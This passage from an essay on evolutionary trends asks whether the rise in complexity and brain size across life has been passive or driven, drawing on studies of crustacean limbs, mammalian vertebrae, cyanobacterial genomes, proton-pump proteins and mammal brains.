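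A stable minimum doesn't show that a trend is passive. With the three-in-four coin, at least one of the sixteen lineages is still on the floor after four steps in about 84 percent of runs. The most common level is a better guide, but a weak bias may not shift it for some time. If the chance of going up is 55 percent, the floor is still the most common level after four steps, with 31 percent of lineages. Gould's bacteria are therefore strong evidence against a powerful bias across all of life, and weaker evidence against a slight one. The test can also err in the other direction. McShea warns that when a group is losing species, the minimum can rise in either kind of trend, because the simplest members may happen to be among the losses.

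A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. In a driven trend, complexity increases from ancestor to descendant more often than it decreases. In a passive trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common, provided the ancestors were far enough above the minimum complexity to become simpler.

A researcher who ignored that last condition would find what looks like a strong upward bias even with the fair coin. The sixteen lineages make 32 upward moves and only 13 downward ones, but if we leave out every move that began on the floor, 13 of each remain. *Evolutionary Trends* also advises starting from an ancestor of intermediate complexity, because the descendants of a very simple one will probably be more complex whatever the mechanism. Counting moves can also miss a driven trend if rises are much rarer than falls but much larger. And palaeontologists can seldom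 be sure that one fossil species is the ancestor of another, so they often have to compare earlier and later members of a genus, or infer from a family tree what the ancestor was like.

The third test doesn't require data on ancestors. It uses *skewness*, which is how lopsided the spread of a group's members is. In a right-skewed group, most species have low values and a few have much higher ones, as with people's incomes. Both kinds of trend can produce this shape in a whole group, so the test measures skewness in *subclades*, smaller branches of the group, that lie far from the floor. If the floor caused the skew, those branches should be roughly symmetrical. For example, if sixteen lineages start at level 10 and each moves up or down one level on each of four fair coin tosses, on average 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of them will end at levels 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14.

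If a bias caused the skew, the branches should be skewed too. Suppose that lineages start at level 10, never fall, and have a one-in-ten chance of rising one level at each step. After four steps, about 656 in every 1,000 are still at level 10, 292 are at level 11, and 52 are higher. The distribution has a long upper tail even though no lineage has been near the floor.

But this depends on upward changes being rare. If the sixteen lineages at level 10 use the three-in-four coin instead, about 0, 1, 3, 7 and 5 of them finish at levels 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Most members are near the top and the tail points downward, even though the trend is strongly driven. A branch may also be right-skewed because it has a lower limit of its own. For example, flying mammals might need some structure that other mammals can lose.

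A single trend can also contain both mechanisms. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, uses skewness to divide a trend into passive and driven portions, and applies the method to the body size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are clam-like shellfish. Whether a trend is passive or driven may also depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates a case in which lineages within each branch spread out passively, but the whole group is driven upward. This can happen if new branches keep starting at a higher level than the branches they came from. McShea simulated something similar, with a strong bias that operated only occasionally, and classed the result as driven.

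A successionist could argue that life's history is mostly aimless change, with a rare leap upward when a new sort of organism appears. That would be a real tendency, and the persistence of bacteria would not refute it. But showing that it exists would require looking just as carefully for rare leaps downward. Gould thought that for every complex way of life there was probably a simpler one that worked equally well, and gave parasites as his example. This too was a guess about the balance between upward and downward changes, since researchers had tested only a few groups when he wrote.

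### Species that multiply and species that die out

The trend in a group can also arise because some species multiply or die out faster than others. Suppose a group has ten species at level 1 and ten at level 3, and new species always stay at the level of their parents. In each million years, a tenth of the species at each level die out. Those at level 1 produce just enough new species to replace their losses, while those at level 3 produce twice as many as they lose. After ten million years there are still ten species at level 1 but about 26 at level 3, and the mean level has risen from 2 to 2.44, although no lineage has changed level.

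Jablonski notes that McShea's category of driven trends leaves this out. The category includes a bias in how new species differ from their parents, but not differences in how many new species arise or how long they last. The trend isn't passive either, because no limit has blocked anything. Someone who expects every trend to be either passive or driven could therefore misread the tests. In this example, comparing ancestors with descendants would reveal no bias, which would suggest a passive trend. If the species at level 1 died out, the minimum would rise to 3, which would suggest a driven one.

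This has probably happened in real animals. Jablonski describes research on the two main groups of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America. The largest species became larger in both groups on both continents, but body size showed no general increase within lineages, so the gain and loss of species seems to have been an important cause. In 1988, Gould also attributed trends largely to differences in the success of species, so his drunkard analogy doesn't fully represent even his own views.

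A trait that natural selection favours within a species can also make the species less successful. In a mammal population, for instance, large individuals may do better than small ones, while large-bodied species are more likely to go extinct. Each lineage could then be growing larger while the average size across the group was not. Many groups also contain so few species that chance can shift their average. If a genus has four species with complexity levels of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the chance loss of one of the simple species raises the mean from 2 to 2.33.

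If intelligent species split into new species more often than others, or lasted longer, intelligence would become more common even if no lineage tended to become more intelligent. This would support the claim of a trend much better than a passive spread would, because intelligence itself would be causing the increase. But showing that intelligence helps individual animals would not be enough to establish this. The evidence would have to come from rates of speciation and extinction, and those rates might show the opposite.

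### What if the trend was passive?

A successionist may answer that none of this matters much. If simple beginnings and enough variation make a rise in maximum complexity likely, something like a human was likely to appear eventually, whether or not evolution had any tendency toward complexity.

The first half of this is right. In the fair-coin model, each lineage has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching level 4 in four steps. If the sixteen lineages are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is about 64 percent, and with 160 lineages it is more than 99.99 percent. Real lineages share ancestors and environments, so there are fewer independent chances than lineages, but life has had many lineages and billions of years. Gould expected that if life started over, some organisms would almost always end up far from the wall, but he didn't expect them to resemble us.

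However, the model may make this look easier than it was, because every level is one ordinary step from the next. If the move from level 3 to level 4 had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 2, the chance that any of the sixteen lineages would reach level 4 in four steps would fall from 64 percent to about 0.2 percent. A passive trend doesn't guarantee that evolution can get past such a step.

Even when some lineage will probably reach an extreme, no particular lineage tends to move toward it. A lineage chosen at the start has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching level 4, however many others there are. A lineage that reaches level 4 is as likely to go down on its next step as up. McShea made this point about primates when he set out his distinction in 1994. If their intelligence had risen passively, he argued, the most intelligent species would be as likely to lose intelligence in later evolution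 as to gain more. The human lineage's past rise would then be no reason to predict a further one, and there would be no upward tendency behind it for AI to inherit.

The most complex organism need not be the most intelligent. By McShea's definition, a wrecked car is still complex because it has many different parts, and he doubts that humans are obviously more complex than other species once the specialized organs of every species are counted. The human brain is presumably very complex, but so are the feathery tentacles of fan worms, and nobody has a way of comparing the two. Intelligence also has a minimum, so its maximum could have risen passively, as could the maximum strength of venom or length of tusks. A passive trend would make intelligence one of many traits that reached an extreme in some lineage, and only if small increases in it were possible and their disadvantages were not too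 great.

A passive trend does not guarantee growth without limit. With the fair coin, the mean reaches 7.5 after 100 steps and 15.5 after 400, so quadrupling the steps only roughly doubles the mean. With the three-in-four coin, it reaches about 50 after 100 steps and about 200 after 400. The maximum can rise faster than the mean if lineages keep multiplying, since more of them will have long runs of luck, but it can never rise by more than one level per step. Moravec and Kurzweil describe a process that speeds up, which would require something more than the fair coin.

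Complexity may also have a ceiling. McShea mentions several possible reasons, including that added parts could begin to interfere with existing ones. If there is a ceiling, the fossil record should show that maximum complexity stopped rising even while the number of species continued to grow.

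## What do measurements of complexity show?

At least one group of animals seems to have reached such a ceiling. In 1974 the palaeontologist John Cisne counted the kinds of legs on water-dwelling arthropods, a group that includes shrimps, crabs and the extinct trilobites. An animal whose legs are all alike gets a low score, while one with separate legs for walking, swimming and handling food gets a higher one. The average and highest scores both rose for about the first half of the last 540 million years and then levelled off, although arthropods kept becoming more diverse.

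Biologists can count more than leg types. McShea argued in 1996 that the word "complexity" covers four separate properties: the number of kinds of parts at one scale, the number of kinds of interactions between parts at one scale, the number of nested levels of parts, and the number of nested levels of interactions. These need not increase together. A heart and a liver are one part each, but the heart has essentially one job and the liver has many. McShea therefore saw no way to say whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite. Whether a balloon is bigger than a cannonball is similarly unclear, because the balloon takes up more space but weighs less.

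| Type of complexity | What researchers count | Evidence by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts at one scale | Kinds of cells, limbs or vertebrae | Cell types increased early in animal history; limbs became more varied in arthropods, and vertebrae in vertebrates |
| Interactions at one scale | Independent processes that shape a growing body | Snail shells gained new ways of coiling, mostly early on |
| Nested parts | Levels of parts within parts, such as animals within a colony | Colonies became more common among sponges and less common among corals |
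| Nested interactions | Levels in the chain of command that directs an embryo's development | Indirect signs of an increase in arthropods as a whole, but the opposite in trilobites |

Nobody disputes that nesting increased when single cells joined to form animals and plants, so McShea looked at the next level up, the colony. For animals as a whole, he found good evidence of a rise in only one of the four types, parts at one scale, and only early in their history. The evidence came from James Valentine and colleagues, who counted the cell types of living animals that seemed to resemble the first members of their groups and plotted the counts against the date when each group arose. McShea distrusted the later part of their curve because biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than other animals and have probably distinguished more of their cell types.

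The studies of smaller groups had a different weakness. Most covered groups in which a trend was already visible, and researchers may have chosen them for that reason. McShea wrote that if he had to take a side, he would say some kinds of complexity had increased in animals. But he thought biologists had examined too few groups to settle the question, and he recommended "emphatic agnosticism".

### Limbs, backbones and bacterial genomes

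The best evidence since then for a driven trend comes from crustaceans. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much the limbs along the body differed from each other in 66 groups of free-living crustaceans, and found that the differences grew over time. They then compared extinct groups from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group had more varied limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the pairs were independent, at least 10 of the 12 would show an increase only about 2 percent of the time.

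This is much stronger evidence than a succession of record-holders, because the rise happened separately in most of the branches. Adamowicz, quoted in Science 2.0, compared the branches to repeated runs of the tape of evolution. The exceptions are mostly parasites or animals from isolated places such as marine caves, which suggests that competition may have driven the trend elsewhere. New groups also tended to appear with more kinds of limbs than average for their time, while groups that died out tended to have more repetitive limbs.

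The cause of the trend is still in some doubt because early crustaceans had long rows of similar limbs, so some lineages may have started near the lower limit of complexity, where most possible changes would increase it. The paper calls the trend "probably driven". Adamowicz also said that the trend does not describe the history of all life.

Backbones are another convenient test because vertebrae are repeated parts that can be compared with each other. McShea had found no bias toward increase when he compared mammals with their ancestors, which left open how mammals came to have such varied backbones. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) added 15 fossil synapsids, the wider group from which mammals evolved, to 35 living mammals. It tested seven mathematical models of how the differences between vertebrae could have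 arisen, using a score that is lower, and therefore better, when a model fits the data closely with few assumptions. A random walk scored −25.5, and a random walk with a steady upward push scored −20.7, the worst of the seven.

The best model scored −105.6 and had two steps. Complexity stayed around one level until it rose in the cynodonts, the branch of synapsids that includes mammals. The second step came with the group of mammals that includes primates, rodents, bats and hoofed animals. After each step, lineages varied around the new level and did not keep climbing. Cynodonts also show signs of a faster metabolism, such as a muscular diaphragm, so Jones and colleagues suspect that the first step had to do with stamina.

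The best-scoring model had an advantage, because Jones and colleagues placed its steps where earlier research had already found backbones becoming more varied. But a model in which mammals moved toward one preferred level scored −100.0, so the steady-push model also compared poorly with other alternatives. The rise was also uneven, because one of the three measures of complexity, the difference between neighbouring vertebrae, fell at the first step.

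In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023), Li, Brinkworth and colleagues used a far larger sample, 1,136 living species, but a cruder measure. They counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest and lower back, and gave higher scores to animals whose vertebrae were divided more evenly between these regions. A southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5, and scores 0.92 on one of their indices. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 11 more vertebrae, but they are divided 6, 23 and 3, so it scores only 0.67.

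Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with some driven component. They estimated ancestors' scores from the family tree and found that increases outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, which suggests a driven trend. But only about 25 to 32 percent of the overall skew in scores came from within smaller groups of mammals. The ancestral scores are also a weak point, because without fossils, a method like theirs estimates an ancestor's score as a kind of weighted average of its living descendants' scores. If the whole group has shifted, the estimate will have shifted too.

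The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Li and colleagues rank whales and dolphins among the mammals with the most complex backbones because many of them have similar numbers of chest and lower-back vertebrae. But the individual vertebrae became simpler and more alike as whales adapted to living in water, which would tend to count as a loss of complexity under a shape-based measure like the one Jones and colleagues used.

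Gould used bacteria to argue that life has no general push toward complexity, so a driven trend toward complexity among bacteria would be a serious objection to his argument. In *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020), Moya, Oliver and colleagues looked for such a trend in the genomes (complete DNA sequences) of 91 cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that live by photosynthesis. Their main measure divides a genome into stretches with different proportions of the four DNA letters, and gives a higher score to genomes with more stretches and bigger differences between them. When they compared ancestors with descendants, leaving out those with below-average scores, the score had risen in 36 cases and fallen in only 2.

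Moya and colleagues' other results were more mixed. Of six measures, four rose with distance from the root of the family tree, one showed no trend and one fell. Genome size and the number of genes showed no trend. The main measure rose in two of the four branches they examined separately and had no clear direction in the other two. They concluded that the trend was driven, probably by natural selection, though they did not test for selection directly.

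Moya and colleagues measured distance from the root by the number of changes that had built up in the bacteria's proteins. This is different from time, because all living cyanobacteria have been evolving for equally long. Their result could therefore mean that fast-changing lineages end up with patchier genomes. Patchier genomes also did not go with more elaborate bodies. Some cyanobacteria produce specialized cells, one type for capturing nitrogen and another for surviving harsh conditions, but the three species with the highest scores produce neither. Another branch scored highly even though its genomes had shrunk and lost genes.

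### Parts that drift apart

The extra complexity in all these cases may have served no purpose. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that the parts of an organism tend to become more different from each other simply because reproduction introduces errors. They called this the *zero-force evolutionary law*, by analogy with Newton's law that a moving object continues in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Natural selection is the force in this analogy, and it can strengthen, cancel or reverse the tendency.

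Suppose an animal has two vertebrae, both 30 millimetres long, and in each period each one is equally likely to become a millimetre longer or shorter. Neither tends to grow, but the average difference between them is 1 millimetre after one period, about 2.2 after four and about 4.5 after sixteen. The same should happen in every lineage, so when McShea worked out an early version of the idea in *The evolution of complexity without natural selection*, he classed any resulting trend as driven, even though selection did not drive it.

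Part of the effect comes from starting with identical parts, which can only become less alike. If two vertebrae already differ by 10 millimetres, they are as likely to become more alike in the next period as less alike, and the average difference stays at 10. But McShea measures complexity by variance, which squares the differences and so gives extra weight to large ones. The average variance would keep rising, so whether the tendency continues can depend on the measure used.

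A more practical objection is that organisms are seldom free of selection, which removes many of the changes that would stop a backbone from working. McShea acknowledges that selection, or mutations that cut development short, might cancel the tendency altogether. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the model with a steady upward push, which represented the zero-force law among other things, came last. Defenders can reply that selection overrode the push. Since this reply would fit almost any result, the law needs evidence from cases where selection is weak. Leonore Fleming and McShea provided some in 2013, when they compared laboratory strains of mutant fruit flies with normal ones. The mutants, which could survive in the lab despite their defects, were more complex on average.

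### How a spare protein became essential

Complexity can also grow without being useful through *constructive neutral evolution*. This begins when one part of an organism happens to be able to compensate for defects in another. Mutations that damage the second part then do no harm, so they can spread by chance. Eventually the organism depends on the first part but works no better than before. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021) recommends testing proposed cases by reconstructing the ancestral version of a structure and checking what it could do.

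Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, did this for a pump that makes certain compartments of the cell acidic. The pump contains a ring of proteins that turns in a membrane and carries protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, across it. In animals the ring consists of one copy of a protein called Vma16 and several copies of another called Vma3. In fungi, a third protein, Vma11, always takes the place on one particular side of Vma16. Yeast, which is a fungus, needs all three for the pump to work. (Finnigan and colleagues counted six proteins in the ring. Later research puts the number higher, but the argument is the same.)

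Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single ancestral protein, whose gene was accidentally duplicated at least 800 million years ago. At first the two copies made identical proteins, so a cell could build its ring from either or both, and losing one copy would have done no harm.

The two sides of Vma16 have different shapes, and the ancestral protein could attach to both. The copy that became Vma3 lost the ability to attach to one side, which did no harm because the other copy could still take that place in the ring. The copy that became Vma11 lost an attachment it needed for other places in the ring, which did no harm because Vma3 could take those. The losses may have happened in either order. Once both had happened, the ring needed both proteins, and a cell that lost either gene would no longer have a working pump. Going back would require a mutation that restored a lost attachment. Many more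 mutations can destroy an attachment than restore one, so the change is unlikely to be reversed.

Finnigan and colleagues tested this history in yeast. They compared the sequences of 139 living members of the protein family, inferred the most probable sequences of their ancestors, and made the ancestral genes in the lab. Yeast without a working pump cannot grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride. The ancestral protein restored growth in yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and together with an ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three. After the duplication, the early versions of Vma3 and Vma11 could each replace only their own modern descendant. When the researchers tied the proteins to one side of Vma16 or the other, the ancestor worked on either side, but each later version worked on only one.

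The lineages leading to the early Vma3 and Vma11 had accumulated 25 and 31 changes respectively, but the researchers found that one change from each was enough to recreate most of the split. When they put the change from Vma11's lineage into the ancestral protein, the protein could no longer do Vma3's job. The change from Vma3's lineage greatly weakened the protein's ability to do Vma11's job.

The third protein might still have given fungi a small advantage that a growth test missed. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, grants that nobody can ever rule this out, but considers neutrality the most reasonable assumption when no advantage is known. Finnigan and colleagues also said they did not know how general their result was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight other duplications that resemble the one in fungi,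 so such changes seem to evolve fairly easily. This does not prove that the change in fungi was neutral, because a useful change could also evolve repeatedly.

Other proteins became more complex in ways that clearly helped. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of four joined units. The ancestral units may have begun to pair up without any benefit, but when the pairs joined into fours, the protein immediately gained useful properties, such as binding oxygen more easily once it had already bound some. Constructive neutral evolution can therefore explain some increases in complexity but not others, so biologists have to examine each case.

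### Shapes that life has not taken

In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared the shapes of living things with artificial shapes. They turned images of 944 specimens from 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, into black silhouettes, then thinned each silhouette to a stick figure. For both versions, they measured how densely and how evenly the shape filled space. They did the same with 15,389 artificial shapes and found that living things occupied only about 0.04% of the range the artificial ones covered. If complexity tends to build up by default, one might expect life to have spread far into the range of complex forms.

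The fraction is less extreme than it seems, because the calculation multiplies the spread on four measures. If living things had 14 percent as much variance as the artificial shapes on each of four independent measures, the product would be about 0.04 percent. The result also depends on which artificial shapes the researchers generated, and silhouettes leave out depth.

The location of the gaps may matter more than their size. Organisms have evolved nearly all the shapes between threads, round blobs and dense branching. Few have evolved the very uneven shapes that Dera and colleagues count as the most complex, such as a small compact body with extremely long, sparse appendages. The researchers attribute this partly to physics and metabolism, since long thin parts break easily and may be too narrow to hold the machinery of a living cell. As new levels of organization evolved, the variety of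 shapes rose from bacteria to single-celled organisms with more complex cells, then fell among many-celled organisms.

Dera and colleagues also describe a bias in mutation that opposes the trend the zero-force law predicts. A complex form depends on many precise steps in development, so a random change is more likely to simplify it than to make it more elaborate. Models of how leaves and teeth develop show this effect. The bias should make complex forms rare, though the most complex organisms can still become more complex over time. If both ideas are right, very simple organisms may tend by default to become more complex, and very complex ones to become simpler.

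### More parts without more intelligence

The crustacean result gives successionists no evidence that intelligence tends to rise, even if it reflects a real tendency in many separate branches. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills measured how many kinds of limbs crustaceans had. A crustacean with more kinds of limbs may handle food better, but the measurement doesn't show that it learns faster or solves harder problems.

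Because McShea's definition leaves out what an organism can do, researchers can measure complexity and intelligence separately and then test whether they are correlated. If researchers instead started with humans, because humans are so capable, and looked for some kind of complexity that humans have a lot of, they would almost certainly find a trend with humans at or near the top. Early DNA researchers similarly expected "advanced" organisms to need larger genomes, but the South American lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a human.

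Complexity has often increased where intelligence was not involved. In fungi, which have no brains, a ring in the proton pump came to need three kinds of protein instead of two, though it still does the same job. Complexity can also fall in a lineage that becomes more intelligent. Jones and colleagues note that the number of skull bones decreased during vertebrate evolution, particularly in the lineage leading to mammals, some of which later evolved the largest brains on Earth.

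A brain can also become more powerful by adding parts of the same kinds. The human cerebral cortex has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, but in 2019 Rebecca Hodge and colleagues matched most of the human cell types they examined to counterparts in the mouse. A measure of complexity that counts cell types would therefore give the two brains similar scores.

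## Have brains grown larger across the history of life?

If a brain can become more powerful by adding more cells of the same kinds, its size may reveal a rise in intelligence that counting its kinds of parts would miss. In 1868 the French palaeontologist Édouard Lartet pointed out that fossil mammals often had small brains, and in the 1870s the American Othniel Marsh turned this observation into a general law of brain growth. The law, now called the *Marsh–Lartet rule*, holds that mammals' brains have tended to get larger relative to their bodies over time. If the rule is right, it is the closest thing in biology to the trend that successionists describe.

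### How large should a brain be?

To test the rule, researchers need to know what brain mass to expect for a given body mass. Brain mass rises with body mass, but less than proportionally. For about a century, biologists described this with a power law, brain mass = a × (body mass)^b, where a and b are constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies mass by ten, a power law makes a straight line with slope b. Some theories predicted a slope of 2/3, the exponent that relates an animal's surface area to its volume. Others predicted 3/4, based on the energy that brains use. With a slope of 2/3, a species that weighs 1,000 times as much as another should have a brain 100 times as heavy. Its brain would make up a tenth as large a share of its body, but would be the same size relative to what the power law predicts.

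Harry Jerison, an American psychologist who measured fossil brains for more than half a century, used such a line to score animals. His *encephalization quotient* is an animal's brain mass divided by its expected brain mass, which is 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. A 3,000-gram cat has an expected brain mass of about 25 grams and an actual brain mass of 25.4 grams, so it scores 1.02. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025) gives chimpanzees a score of a little over 2 and people about 6.

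Body mass predicts brain mass well. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, found that it accounted for 87 percent of the variation in brain size among 174 land-living species of Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and weasels. But according to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, mammals of the same body size can have brains that differ tenfold in size.

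Any score of this kind depends on drawing the line correctly, and the true relationship is probably not a straight line. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, compared 4,679 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. A single gentle curve fitted them better than one straight line or a separate line for each class. Brain mass rises more slowly with body mass among large animals than among small ones. For a sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms, and the curve predicts about 7. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is 65 percent of the straight line's prediction and 111 percent of the curve's.

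Fitting a straight line to brain and body sizes that follow a curve can make relative brain size seem to have grown when it hasn't. Suppose that every species had exactly the brain size that the curve predicts, so that no lineage had ever gained or lost relative brain size. A straight line fitted to these species would run above the smallest and largest animals and below those in the middle. A lineage that grew from the size of a mouse to the size of a sheep would therefore seem to have gained relative brain size, and would seem to have lost it if it then grew to the size of an elephant. Mammals have tended to get larger over time, so researchers who fitted straight lines had many chances to make this mistake.

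Baker and colleagues traced the curve to how brain mass varies with body mass within species. They examined 376 vertebrate species with measurements from at least ten individuals each, and found that brain mass rose less steeply with body mass among individuals of larger species. When they allowed for this, the curve across species disappeared. Nobody yet knows why large species differ in this way.

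### A trend in three groups of mammals

In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024), the same three researchers, Venditti, Baker and Barton, had already used the curve to test the Marsh–Lartet rule. They combined the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species with a dated family tree. For each branch of the tree, their model estimated how fast relative brain size changed compared with a background rate for all mammals. It then lengthened the branches where change was fast and shortened those where it was slow, so that 10 million years at four times the background rate counted as 40 million. Adding up the adjusted branch lengths from the base of the tree to a living species gives the total change in that species' ancestry, counting both increases and decreases.

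If increases and decreases had been equally common, species whose brain size had changed a lot over their evolution would not, on average, have larger brains than species whose brain size had changed little. If they do, most of the change must have been upward.

Across all mammals, species whose lineages had undergone more evolutionary change had larger brains for their bodies, which seemed to support the rule. Venditti and colleagues then let the relationship differ between ten groups, most of them orders, and found it in only three. It was strongest in primates, nearly as strong in carnivores and about half as strong in rodents. None of the other groups had a detectable trend, and neither did the rest of the mammals combined, so the apparent trend across all mammals came from these three groups.

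This rules out a law that applies to mammals in general. It still leaves successionists with a fair amount of support, though, because the three groups contain 773 of the 1,436 species in the ten groups and include rodents, the largest order of mammals.

Primates are the most striking case. Brain mass increased along more than 80 percent of primate branches in the evolutionary tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 percent, so growing bodies explain some of the increase in absolute brain mass but not all. Venditti and colleagues conclude that relative brain size in primates has been rising for more than 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, it changed at 23 times the background rate. That is extremely fast but not unique, since the rate was nearly 21 times the background on the branch leading to an African mouse, *Mus musculoides*, and 16 times on the branch leading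 to elephants. These rates measure the speed of change, not its direction.

The primate result looks like a driven trend, so McShea's argument about a passive rise in primate intelligence may not apply. A successionist can reasonably reply that at least one branch of life has had a strong and lasting tendency toward larger brains.

The method is better at finding trends than at ruling them out. If relative brain size had risen at the same steady pace in every lineage, all living species would have changed by the same amount, and the test would have no differences to compare. The lack of a detectable trend in bats or whales is therefore weaker evidence than the trend in primates. Fossils can help because they show brain sizes at earlier dates.

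### Bodies first, brains later

One of the biggest gaps in the fossil record of mammal brains was the Palaeocene, the ten million years after the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Jerison thought mammals' bodies grew first, while their brains kept pace, and that relative brain size increased only later. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues instead inferred increases in relative brain size after the extinction in *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), but their data included no Palaeocene fossils.

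Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, reported 34 new scans of skulls from the Palaeocene and the following period, the Eocene. Relative brain size fell in the Palaeocene because bodies grew faster than brains. It then rose in the Eocene in several groups independently, including primates, rodents, carnivores and both main groups of hoofed mammals. Most of the growth was in the *neocortex*, the outer layer of the brain that combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements. The regions for smell did not grow in proportion.

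The mammals that took over from the dinosaurs did so without larger brains, though one might expect a larger brain to be especially useful after a catastrophe, when animals have to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Bertrand and colleagues think that there was so much unused space and food at first that growing larger bodies was enough, and that brains became more important as the world filled up and competition increased. The timing fits this explanation, but researchers can't tell from skulls how intense competition was.

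The Palaeocene fall may be smaller than it appears. Bertrand and colleagues used a straight line to relate brain size to body size, and compared small mammals from the age of dinosaurs with much larger ones from afterwards. Venditti and colleagues suspect that straight lines have produced many reports of brains lagging behind bodies, and cite this study as an example. The later rise is more secure because it also appears in animals of the same size, where the choice between a line and a curve makes no difference. *Arctocyon*, a Palaeocene mammal, weighed about 16 kilograms and had a brain of about 7 grams, while a coyote weighs about 15 kilograms and has a brain ten times as heavy.

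Body mass is the weak point in many fossil studies because researchers have to estimate it from bones. Several studies had reported that the relative brain size of whales jumped about 34 million years ago. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* (Waugh and Thewissen, 2021) showed that this pattern was false and resulted from using different methods to estimate body size for whales from before and after that date.

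### Did hunters and prey drive each other?

Jerison also compared the brains of fossil carnivores and hoofed mammals that lived at the same time. Brains grew larger relative to body size in both groups over time, and the carnivores' relative brain size stayed larger on average. Sunnyvale Book Club's *Ever Since Darwin, 6* (2008) summarizes an essay in which Gould discussed this. Carnivores presumably put pressure on herbivores to evolve larger brains, then evolved larger brains themselves in response. Dawkins and Krebs described the same kind of arms race in the evolution of legs.

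The newer evidence supports parts of this account. Bertrand and colleagues found no detectable difference in relative brain size between Palaeocene herbivores and the meat-eaters and omnivores of the same epoch. In the Eocene, brains grew relative to body size in both groups, and were now relatively larger in the meat-eaters and omnivores. An arms race that began once ecosystems had filled up would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that favoured larger brains in both groups, and more strongly in the meat-eaters and omnivores.

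If the race had continued on both sides, both predators and prey should show a trend. Venditti and colleagues found one in carnivores and in rodents, which many smaller carnivores eat, but not in even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and antelopes, which are typical prey of large carnivores. Predators and prey also overlap a lot, even though their averages differ. In the data of Jerison and colleagues, the small horse *Mesohippus*, which lived about 32 million years ago, has an encephalization quotient of 0.77, while the sabre-toothed predator *Hoplophoneus*, from the same time, has one of 0.33 to 0.39.

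### The growing neocortex

Jerison died while his 2025 paper was under review, and his co-authors published it with unusually frank warnings. It covers 172 brains and *endocasts* (casts of the space inside the skull). The neocortex made up about 20 percent of the brain's outer surface in mammals 60 million years ago and makes up about 50 percent today, a rise of 5 percentage points every 10 million years. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 15 and 58 percent.) Primates have the highest values, about 80 percent.

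Palaeontologists once used horses' toes as evidence for orthogenesis, and in 1948 Tilly Edinger, the founder of the study of fossil brains, made horses' brains a famous example too. The table uses measurements from Jerison and colleagues.

| Horse | Age in millions of years | Body mass (kg) | Brain or endocast volume (ml) | Encephalization quotient | Neocortex share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyracotherium* | 53 | 11 | 24 | 0.41 | 22% |
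| *Mesohippus* | 32 | 29 | 86 | 0.77 | 42% |
| *Merychippus* | 15 | 106 | 232 | 0.86 | 52% |
| *Pliohippus* | 5 | 170 | 289 | 0.79 | 50% |
| Arabian horse | Living | 400 | 669 | 1.03 | 52% |
| Draft horse | Living | 800 | 881 | 0.85 | 50% |

The later animals clearly had larger brains relative to body size than *Hyracotherium*, though these animals do not form a single line of descent. Most of the change had happened by 15 million years ago, and the neocortex share has stayed at about half since then.

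Jerison's co-authors warn that his methods ignored how closely the species are related, so several members of one family may count as independent evidence. They don't know how he handled broken endocasts, and they could not trace the sources of all the body masses. The choice of animals is also a problem, because 19 of the 41 living specimens are primates and none are rodents, bats or shrews, which together make up about two thirds of mammal species. Primates don't account for the whole rise, though, because the other living mammals in the sample average about 55 percent. Bertrand and colleagues, whose methods do allow for relatedness, also found that the neocortex expanded in the Eocene. The increase is therefore fairly well established for the groups that researchers have studied, but its size for mammals as a whole is uncertain.

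Some living mammals still have a proportionally small neocortex. A koala's covers only 28 to 30 percent of its brain, which would have been ordinary for a mammal 45 million years ago.

### Social life and survival

Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, compared relative brain size with date of appearance in 511 fossil and living species. The pace of change varied widely between groups. According to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, there is little sign that brains grew in the entire history of cats, whereas growth sped up in dogs and in monkeys and apes. Shultz and Dunbar found faster growth in groups where more of the living genera form lasting bonds, in pairs or in close-knit social groups. Nearly all living cats are solitary. They attribute the pattern to the mental demands of keeping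 track of partners and rivals.

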